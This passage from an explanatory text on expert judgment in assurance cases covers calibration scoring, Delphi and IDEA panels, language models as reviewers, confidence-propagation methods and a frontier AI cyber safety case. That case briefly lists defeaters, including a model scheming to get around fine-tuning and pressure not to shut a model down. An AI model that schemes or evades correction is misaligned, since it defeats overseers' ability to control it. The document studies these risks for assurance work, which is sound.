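| Chloe | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0% |

Six of the ten true values fell outside Chloe's narrow ranges. Her information score is three times Anna's, but her calibration score is several hundred times lower. Colson and Cooke report that in real panels, information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so calibration mostly determines the weights.

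### How experts score

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with about 320 experts. They found that 233 of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. If all the experts had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have scored below 0.05 by chance. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom scored below 0.05.

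The score measures how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge, so an engineer whose middle estimates are excellent can still fail by making the ranges too narrow. The result therefore does not mean that three-quarters of experts are wrong about their subjects. Misjudging those limits is still a worrying weakness for the expert-judgment pattern, because people who declare an ODD complete are claiming that nothing important lies beyond what they know.

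Credentials do little to identify well-calibrated experts. In one study, nine specialists estimated how much damage invasive species from ships had done to fishing and water supplies around the Great Lakes. All nine had suitable jobs and qualifications, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Colleagues' opinions are little help either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. A CV in the shuttle company's file is therefore good evidence that a person knows about cameras, but not that the person can judge the limits of that knowledge.

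### Cross-validation and its critics

In early tests of the classical model, researchers scored the weighted answers on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, which favoured the model. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the result on the rest. Cooke and colleagues used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten seed questions there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they averaged the results over all 45.

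Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had earlier found the same in 26 of 33. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are good, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. But a regulator who fears overconfidence more than wide ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights.

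Cooke co-wrote both of these analyses, and some other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one set of studies and none in a larger one. All three removed one seed question at a time and tested the weighted answer on it.

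Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased, and illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert's weight rises to four times the second's. Their combined probability of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was removed. The reply is convincing about this kind of test, but it doesn't show that performance weights always help. In one of the 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analysts used to set them. In another study, on ice sheets, seven experts' weights swung between zero and one depending on which seed questions were used.

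Such swings raise the possibility that good scores are just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling each panel a thousand times, randomly reassigning the answers to each question among its members. If the differences between experts were luck, real panels should look like scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the differences may be noise in about a fifth of panels. In most panels, then, some members really did perform better than others on the questions they were given, but the test cannot show whether the same people would still be better next year.

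Ten seed questions are also very few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions cannot establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The model is better at detecting the large differences that are common in practice than small ones.

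Calleo raises a newer objection, that the formula for C assumes the seed questions are independent when their answers often share a cause. If all ten of the shuttle company's tests took place in the same unusually hazy week, the haze could push every true value in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

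Some of the experts who failed may therefore have been unlucky, but the worst scores are too low to be explained by bad luck. Roughly a third of the experts in the 33 studies scored below 0.0001. Even if the seed questions carried only half the information that the formula assumes, a score of 0.0001 would rise to only about 0.014.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The classical model combines the experts' answers by arithmetic and does not require them to talk to one another. Three other procedures rely on the experts exchanging views.

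| Procedure | What the experts do | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds | Average of the last round, or consensus |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Write down their own judgments, then discuss them with a facilitator | The group agrees on what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe |
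| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Estimate alone, discuss the differences, then estimate again in private | Average of the second estimates |

The Delphi procedure has the longest record of trials. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, compared Delphi groups with simple averages of judgments from people who never interacted. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Exchanging reasons and keeping people from dominating one another both seem to help.

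*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the IDEA protocol to rank emerging issues. To protect members from peer pressure, it kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, experts gave lower and upper estimates as well as a best estimate, which makes people think about how they might be wrong before they settle on an answer.

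One IDEA experiment resembles the shuttle team's task because its questions had yes-or-no answers. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people read 25 claims from social science and judged whether repeating each study would give the same result. They were right about 84% of the time. The paper also notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average, although a person's confidence in a particular judgment may carry some information. A chairman should therefore record how sure each member is about each point, rather than give more weight to whoever sounds surest in general. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends a similar procedure for reviewing scientific papers, which is much like reviewing an assurance case.

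The way analysts combine experts' estimates also affects accuracy. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. When the analysts instead combined the experts' full probability distributions and took the median of the result, they got a number quite close to 200.

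Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can be even worse. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert who gives a range of 0 to 1 and another who gives 10 to 11. The average is a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes and which hides their disagreement.

### Agreement about the same document

The shuttle team has no true value to compare its verdict with when it reads an ODD, so a regulator may look to agreement among the members for reassurance. But experts can disagree a great deal about the same text. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE* while building a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Like an assurance case, a research proposal is a written argument that readers must judge without an answer key.

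Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. For each prompt, four researchers scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

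| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion alone did not increase agreement between the two pairs, and agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly after discussing the question. When such a researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement reached 83%, though on fewer than twenty comparisons.

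This is limited evidence about engineering, because the researchers sometimes judged proposals outside their own specialities, and ranking proposals by promise is probably harder than checking a list of road conditions. Agreement is also a different measure from accuracy.

The recorded discussions are more useful because they show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody did not know about relevant earlier work. A company can prevent some of these disagreements by having members restate the question and by giving everyone the same documents. Another 21% arose because the researchers valued importance, novelty and practicality differently. A written acceptance criterion should reduce such disagreements about an ODD. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and better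 documentation would not remove these disagreements.

### Language models as reviewers

A company may be tempted to add a language model to the team if experts are scarce and often disagree. *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Newer models have since overtaken all four. The cases covered a lane-keeping system, a driverless car's path-prediction component, a pain-relief pump and a messaging server.

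Each model reviewed each case against four criteria: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure follows the rules of GSN, whether it is clear and complete enough to understand, and whether it withstands criticism. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this gave 960 reviews. The models rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and nearly all their average ratings fell between 2.5 and 3.75.

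Although the averages were similar, the models disagreed about individual reviews. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The measure is somewhat harsh here because it treats ratings of 2 and 3 as being as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5. Even so, a developer could not have substituted one model's rating for another's.

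There was no answer key, so one of the paper's authors rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was. Reviews improved greatly when the prompt set out the steps of a review. DeepSeek-R1, for example, correctly flagged an unsupported claim in the pump's case about protection against overdoses. But all four models missed some unsupported goals, and Gemini wrongly flagged another goal in the same case as lacking evidence.

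The models also criticized documents that the cases cited but nobody had given them. Their input was insufficient, and a competent human reviewer would have asked for the missing documents. A company that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore give it the full package and tell it to list anything missing before it judges.

A model that approves almost everything is a more serious danger. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. Its approval was almost worthless as evidence, because it was only 1.06 times as likely for a sound proposal as for a weak one. With a more aggressive prompt, the model caught 55.6% of the weak proposals and still accepted 74.4% of the sound ones, which raised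 the ratio to about 1.7. The file should include the wording of the prompt alongside the verdict, because a change of wording can make a lenient reviewer strict.

The TASTE benchmark tested much newer models. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where that researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would match the choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce.

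Several of those other models came out after Fable 5, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. On this evidence, a model's vote should not count as an expert's vote on such questions. However, the benchmark measures agreement with people, so it cannot show whether a model was sometimes right where the researchers were wrong.

Some of the errors have simple causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A company can guard against this by asking in both orders and discarding any answer that changes. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that this affected. Letting Fable 5 reason longer raised its score from 48% to 60%.

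Running one model five times is not equivalent to asking a team of five people, because the runs share the same training and probably miss the same things. A model is more useful for suggesting what an ODD might have left out, because the team can check each suggestion. False alarms take the team some time to check, but they do not make the shuttle less safe.

### From numbers to yes-or-no verdicts

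Experts in the studies of the classical model gave numerical estimates, but an expert can't give a 90% range for a verdict such as "complete". Experts can also give the probability that a statement is true, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains. Each member of the shuttle team could write, "I am 85% sure that the ODD omits nothing important." To check whether such statements are calibrated, a company would need dozens of verdicts with known outcomes, but most teams judge only a few documents a year.

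Predicting whether a study's result will replicate is a closer match, because people read a document, answered yes or no, and later learned whether they were right. But social scientists have seen many studies fail to replicate and know the warning signs, such as a surprising result from a small sample. A team judging the ODD of a new kind of vehicle has fewer past failures to learn from, so 84% is probably optimistic for that team.

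Planted omissions are a practical substitute for seed questions. The runway team found seven of the eight conditions that its company had deleted from an older ODD. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 47% to nearly 100%. The company should also include some documents from which it has deleted nothing, because otherwise a team that objects to everything would appear excellent.

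Experts are probably overconfident in their verdicts as well as in their numerical estimates. An engineer gives too narrow a range by failing to imagine how the answer could be much higher or lower, just as a team misses glare by failing to imagine that condition on the road. Averaging helps less with verdicts. When people estimate a distance, high and low errors can cancel out, but averaging can't correct for a condition that most of the team overlooked.

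A completeness claim therefore needs a different way of combining opinions. Suppose each member of a five-person team has a 40% chance of thinking of glare, independently of the others. If the team adds a condition only when a majority has thought of it, it will catch glare about 32% of the time. If it investigates every condition that any member names, it will catch glare about 92% of the time. That gain depends on the members' differences. If five people had the same training and would all think of glare or all overlook it, they would catch it 40% of the time under either rule.

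## Calculating confidence in the conclusion

Some doubt remains about a team's verdict even after the team has investigated every condition its members named. Several methods are meant to combine doubts about the team, its inputs and its verdict into a single number for confidence in the top claim. The shuttle figures below are all invented, and the methods give noticeably different results from them.

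### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

In ordinary probability, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. A reviewer who gives "the inputs were sufficient" a probability of 0.80 must also give "the inputs were insufficient" 0.20, even without evidence of a gap. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, lets the reviewer leave part of the total unassigned. Belief is the share that supports the claim, disbelief is the share that supports its opposite, and uncertainty is the remainder. The three add up to 1.

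Few people can state these shares directly. Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore developed a way to elicit qualitative and quantitative uncertainty together. In the Confiance.ai version, the assessor gives a decision, from 0 (reject the claim) to 1 (accept it), and a confidence in that decision, also from 0 to 1. Two formulas link the answers to the theory:

```
confidence = belief + disbelief
decision   = [1 + belief − disbelief] / 2
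```

"Confidence" here measures only how much the assessor knows, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere in assurance. An assessor who answers 0.85 for the decision and 0.90 for confidence has a belief of 0.80, a disbelief of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.10. A decision of 0.5 with no confidence means that the assessor has no evidence, while 0.5 with full confidence means that strong evidence on each side balances out. Both would be 0.5 as ordinary probabilities. Some pairs of answers are impossible, such as a decision of 0.95 with a confidence of 0.50, which would require a negative disbelief. Whoever runs the elicitation has to return such pairs to the assessor.

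Suppose the assessor's belief is 0.90 in team adequacy, 0.80 in input sufficiency and 0.85 in the verdict. The inference also needs a value, because even an adequate team with sufficient inputs can be wrong. Let that be 0.95. If the four are independent, belief in the top claim is their product:

```
0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58
```

Every value is at least 0.80, but the result is only a little above 0.5. Independence is also doubtful here, because a team that has never thought about glare is likely to get both its inputs and its verdict wrong.

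The assessor's competence and independence affect these numbers too. In *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2022) thank Christophe Gabreau for answering the questionnaire that assessed the argument in their case study. Gabreau also led the work on argument patterns for ACAS-Xu. That experience is a good reason to trust the answers, but a regulator would also want answers from someone who doesn't write such arguments.

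### What a failed goal does to the claim

Calculating disbelief in the conclusion requires a separate rule. For many arguments, a sensible rule is that the conclusion is false if any premise is false. For example, a control unit that is safe only when all three of its channels work is unsafe if one channel fails.

This rule does not fit the expert-judgment pattern, because a failed goal normally removes support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose the assessor also has a disbelief of 0.05 in team adequacy, 0.15 in input sufficiency and 0.05 in the verdict. The rule would combine these into a disbelief of about 0.23 in the claim that the operational design domain (ODD) is complete. That 0.23 should be counted as uncertainty, so the correct result is a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.42.

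The verdict goal needs more care because it can be false in two ways. If the team never reached a conclusion, the claim lacks support. If the team concluded that glare is missing, the company has evidence against the claim and should record disbelief.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a method that uses no numbers. Every claim is true, false or uncertain. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, whatever the values of the sub-claims. To count a claim as true, an assessor needs evidence that points clearly one way, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from a trusted source by a sound method. Somebody must also have looked for counter-evidence.

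One example is a program that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. The developer claims that it does as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person, and supports this with a test in which the program matched experts looking at the same photographs. But experts may find more cracks on site than in photographs. That doubt is unresolved, so the top claim stays uncertain however good the test was.

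Hafver and colleagues note that their rule has a probabilistic version, which treats ignorance as a probability of 0.5:

```
P(claim) = P(sub-claims) × P(justification) + 0.5 × [1 − P(justification)]
```

For the shuttle, the sub-claim is the verdict, with a confidence of 0.85. The justification consists of team adequacy, input sufficiency and the inference, with a combined confidence of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The formula gives 0.74, higher than the product of 0.58, because it assumes that an ODD with no valid support still has an even chance of being complete. Hafver and colleagues advise against using the formula because its result looks more precise than the knowledge behind it.

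### Updating a prior probability

Bayes' theorem replaces that arbitrary 0.5 with an estimate of how likely the claim was before the team met. It also requires knowing how often the team accepts a complete ODD and how often it accepts an incomplete one.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 ODDs like the shuttle's are complete. The team accepts 95% of the complete ones, which is 665, and 20% of the 300 incomplete ones, which is 60. Of the 725 it accepts, 665 are complete, so a yes raises the probability from 0.70 to about 0.92. The team rejects 35 complete ODDs and 240 incomplete ones, so a no changes the probability more, lowering it from 0.70 to about 0.13.

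Poor inputs raise the rate of false acceptance. If the weather records stop in September and the team therefore accepts 60% of incomplete ODDs, it accepts 180 of them, and the probability that an accepted ODD is complete is only about 0.79. If the regulator is 80% sure that the inputs were sufficient, the average number of false acceptances is 84, and the probability is about 0.89. A team that accepted everything would leave the probability at its starting value of 0.70. Doubt about the team's judgment should move the probability toward that starting value, not toward zero.

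These probabilities are hard to estimate. The runway team's rehearsal with deleted conditions is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. If an incomplete ODD typically lacks one condition of that kind, the team's false acceptance rate could be as high as 0.53, and the probability that an ODD is complete once the team has accepted it could be anywhere from about 0.81 to nearly 1. The prior of 0.70 is even harder to support, because nobody ever confirms that an ODD was complete.

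A second expert's agreement adds confidence only if that expert makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that both experts have the original rates of 95% and 20%.

| How the two experts' answers are related | Complete ODDs both accept | Incomplete ODDs both accept | Probability after two yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 632 | 12 | 0.98 |
| Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 648 | 36 | 0.95 |
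| Always identical | 665 | 60 | 0.92 |

Two experts who always err together are worth exactly as much as one, which is why team adequacy includes breadth as well as competence.

### Separate argument legs

Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate lines of argument, known as legs. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to support its claim about how rarely the software in the main protection system would fail when needed. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several ways to build such a pair. A mathematical proof can accompany statistical testing, or a simple argument can cover the weak points of an elaborate one. Two teams can also judge the same evidence without communicating.

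Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their combined doubt is the product of their individual doubts. Two legs that each give 90% confidence would then give 99% together. They think independence is unlikely in practice, and point out that physicists around the world checked one another's work for more than a century and still overstated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light. Dependence can also help in principle, if somebody designs the second leg to avoid the weaknesses of the first.

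Multiplying doubts can overstate confidence even when the experts are independent. Each shuttle expert leaves a doubt of about 0.08. Multiplying the two doubts gives a confidence of 0.99, while Bayes' theorem gives 0.98. The results differ because each expert's 0.92 already includes the prior of 0.70, so multiplying the doubts in effect counts the prior twice.

A second leg is most valuable when the first depends on an assumption that more evidence cannot check. Bloomfield and Littlewood's example is a protection system that responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row. This gives 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real operation. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, and conservatively treats the claim as false when they don't, the doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further tests can reduce the statistical half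 of that doubt but not the half that comes from the assumption, which a different kind of argument might reduce.

The shuttle company could add a log of trial runs as a second leg of the argument, alongside its team's verdict. This leg depends on the assumption that the trial runs resemble later service, and the company would probably ask the same camera specialist, brake engineer and bus driver whether they do. The diagram would show two legs, but anything the group overlooked could undermine both.

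Yamagata and Matsuno, in *Algebraic Approach for Confidence Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, find the same problem in a published argument that a computer simulation correctly reproduces the growth of lymphoid tissue. They prove, without using probabilities, that a second leg increases confidence if each leg has some evidence that the other lacks and the argument meets two conditions on its form. Two legs of the simulation argument cite images "verified by domain experts", and one of those legs has no other evidence. A reader can't tell whether the experts or their opinions were the same, so that leg may not increase confidence. Yamagata and Matsuno recommend describing the experts' opinions explicitly. A full expert-judgment argument under each leg would do so, and would also show whether the legs rely on any of the same experts.

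### The NASA critique

By 2016, researchers had proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' own examples where they could, then altered them slightly to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example did not lend itself to a counterexample.

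One Dempster-Shafer technique gave a score of 0.80 for the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was almost entirely unfavourable. The score fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. Next they merged nineteen of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. The score should not depend so heavily on how finely an analyst divides the hazards.

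The unfavourable evidence in this example was hidden among many good results. Averaging can hide a weak goal in the expert-judgment pattern in the same way. If the team scores 0.90, the verdict 0.85 and the inputs 0.05, the average is 0.60. Multiplying the three scores together, and then by 0.95 for the inference, gives about 0.04. An author who must use numbers should not average the three goals, because the argument needs all of them.

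Another counterexample directly concerns team adequacy. One technique rates a hazard log by asking whether its verifier is independent, whether the file identifies the responsible manager, and whether there are attendance records and information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers whom everyone knows to be hopelessly incompetent. They work independently, the file names their manager, they attended the workshops, and there is plenty of information showing their incompetence. Because the technique checks whether documents exist but not what they contain, every answer can be an emphatic yes, and the log is rated highly trustworthy.

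A third technique used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the calculated confidence in safety was 89%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90%, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86%. Someone who completely distrusted the list would hardly be 86% confident that the system was safe. An ODD is a similar list, so a regulator should try extreme values like these before trusting any network that treats completeness as one input among several.

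Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a technique can fail in unusual cases and still be accurate on average, but showing that would take experiments or historical studies. They found few of either. The best was an experiment in which 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers typically differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. That is close to the 0.62 to 1.03 points by which students differed from their own earlier answers. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the experimenters had apparently used the same data to set up the technique and to test it, and agreement with students doesn't show that the technique's answers are correct.

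They are also not persuaded that a systematic method must be better than an unsystematic one. For example, a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable but useless. They propose three tests: different people should get similar results from the same argument, acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The third test is the most important. It is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety cases confidential.

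### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Before the NASA study, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright had argued the opposing view in *Confidence*, that nobody can assess risk properly without putting a number on the confidence in a claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example for each side. Different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left those doubts out.

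Assurance 2.0 addresses the critique mainly by changing the order of work. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to be logically sound before anyone calculates a probability for it. They also want the people who write the argument to search for defeaters and resolve them. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, in which no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat probability as one of four perspectives, alongside logical soundness, challenge by critics, and the risks that remain.

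This works well for the 21 hazards. If the evidence for one hazard is unfavourable, the claim about that hazard lacks support, so every claim above it does too, and the assessor stops before calculating anything. It helps less when the engineers are incompetent but their file looks complete. Someone still has to read the file and judge their competence, and a wrong judgment would let the argument pass as sound.

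Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work used two formulas. The product rule multiplies confidence in the premises, as in the belief calculation above. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts about the premises and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit that holds even when the premises depend on one another. With the shuttle's figures, the doubts are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 0.50.

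| Rule | What the rule assumes | Result for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Nothing about how the premises are related | At least 0.50 |
| Product | The premises are independent | 0.58 |
| Hafver and colleagues' probabilistic version | Independence, and an even chance that the claim is true if the justification fails | 0.74 |

A regulator who required 0.70 would reject the case under two of these rules and accept it under the other, although the assessor's opinions are the same under all three.

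In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum of doubts for general use. Both formulas produce very low values for large arguments and barely depend on how the argument works. A claim may have several sub-claims because they cover different circumstances or because they address the same circumstances in diverse ways. In the second case, confidence should rise with each sub-claim, but the older formulas treat every sub-claim as one more thing that could go wrong. The new method uses different formulas for these cases, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the NASA counterexamples do not affect it. They still consider the older formulas right for some steps. The step that combines the three goals of the expert-judgment pattern is probably one of them, because the argument needs all three.

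Their treatment of evidence fits the pattern closely. They separate a "measured" claim, which states what the evidence is, from a "useful" claim, which states what it means. For the shuttle, the measured claim is that the team concluded that the ODD is complete, and the useful claim is that the ODD is complete. A side-claim states the conditions under which the step from the measured claim to the useful claim is valid, here an adequate team and sufficient inputs. Confidence in the useful claim is its probability given the measured claim, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. The probability is 0.92, from Bayes' theorem, and confidence in the side-claim is 0.90 × 0.80, so confidence in the useful claim is 0.66. This is deliberately cautious, because it assumes zero probability that the ODD is complete if either condition fails.

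Many practitioners are unconvinced by such calculations. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite interviews with 19 people who work with assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities.

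### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried the older Assurance 2.0 formulas on a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their case is meant to show that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. They examined one small part, the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Its subclaims are that detecting the attack takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and shutting down the model at most one.

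This fragment contains seven assigned probabilities: three for the evidence, three for the side-claims attached to it, and one for the assumption that the three activities follow one another without delay. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product rule gave a confidence of about 0.17. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. Each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% for the fragment to reach 95%. The expert-judgment pattern has only four elements, but each would still need about 98.7% to reach 95% by the product rule, and few regulators could be that sure of a team's competence.

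Barrett and colleagues point out that the formulas also penalise thoroughness, because every new claim that is less than certain lowers the overall confidence. If the shuttle company added a goal stating that it had disclosed all other expert verdicts, and the assessor gave that goal a confidence of 0.95, overall confidence would fall from 0.58 to 0.55. The company would score higher if it left the goal out, even though the regulator would then have less information.

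Barrett and colleagues obtained probabilities for the individual parts from a Delphi exercise that used language models instead of a human panel. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and gave them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of all the answers, and estimated again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final answer was an average weighted towards the copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

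The method was tested on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the training data ended. The models were better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, partly because they gave less extreme probabilities. The models also tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, though this could be chance (p = 0.053).

The method then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case would prove valid. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including those for the defeaters that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down (67%) and that serious attacks go undisclosed (69%). The estimate was 19% for the eighth defeater, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

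Barrett and colleagues consider this consistency an advantage because outsiders can repeat the procedure. But it does not show that the estimates are accurate, since copies of one model probably make the same mistakes. Seven answers of around two-thirds also barely distinguish serious defeaters from minor ones. The weighting is questionable too, because a Delphi exercise relies on participants changing their minds when they hear a good reason, and this version gives less weight to those who do. The test questions were about public events, and success on them is weak evidence that a model can estimate whether a company would follow its own shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved for now, alone or with help from models.

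Their most practical use of the numbers is to decide what to work on next. Answering the doubt about whether attacks could go undetected for weeks would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the doubt about pressure to keep the model online would raise it only to 0.20. The shuttle company can make the same comparison. Raising input sufficiency from 0.80 to 0.95 would lift the product from 0.58 to 0.69, while raising team adequacy from 0.90 to 0.95 would lift it only to 0.61. Obtaining the winter weather records is probably more useful than recruiting another specialist. That conclusion depends much less on the exact values than the 0.58 figure does, although it still assumes that the assessor has ranked the doubts correctly.

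When a decision needs a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make it part of the claim, so that the argument has to support it with evidence. For example, the manufacturer could claim that the runway detector meets an unlisted condition on fewer than 1 approach in 1,000, instead of claiming that the detector's ODD is complete and attaching a confidence of 0.58. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 approaches without an unlisted condition would support the new claim at 95% confidence, and the experts would only have to judge whether the rule's assumptions hold.

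## Accident inquiries in which an expert judgment proved wrong

The probabilities in the driverless-shuttle example are invented, and companies rarely publish expert judgments that turned out to be wrong. But after a serious accident, an inquiry may publish who made a judgment, what they had seen and what they concluded. The losses of the space shuttle Columbia, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the British patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 all followed a favourable expert judgment about something dangerous. None of the organisations involved used the expert-judgment pattern, so the table reconstructs the argument each implicitly relied on.

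| | Columbia (2003) | 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | Nimrod XV230 (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The foam strike does not endanger the orbiter | The flight-control function MCAS is safe enough to certify | The safety case identifies the aircraft's hazards and deals with them |
| Team | Engineers from NASA and its contractors | FAA specialists, and Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority | QinetiQ as independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence project team |
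| Inputs | Launch film, damage models and old impact tests | Boeing's account of MCAS and of how pilots would respond | Reports by BAE Systems |
| Verdict | The foam did not penetrate the tiles or the wing's leading edge | Certificate of March 2017 | Signature accepting BAE Systems' work |

### Columbia: a damage model far outside its tested range

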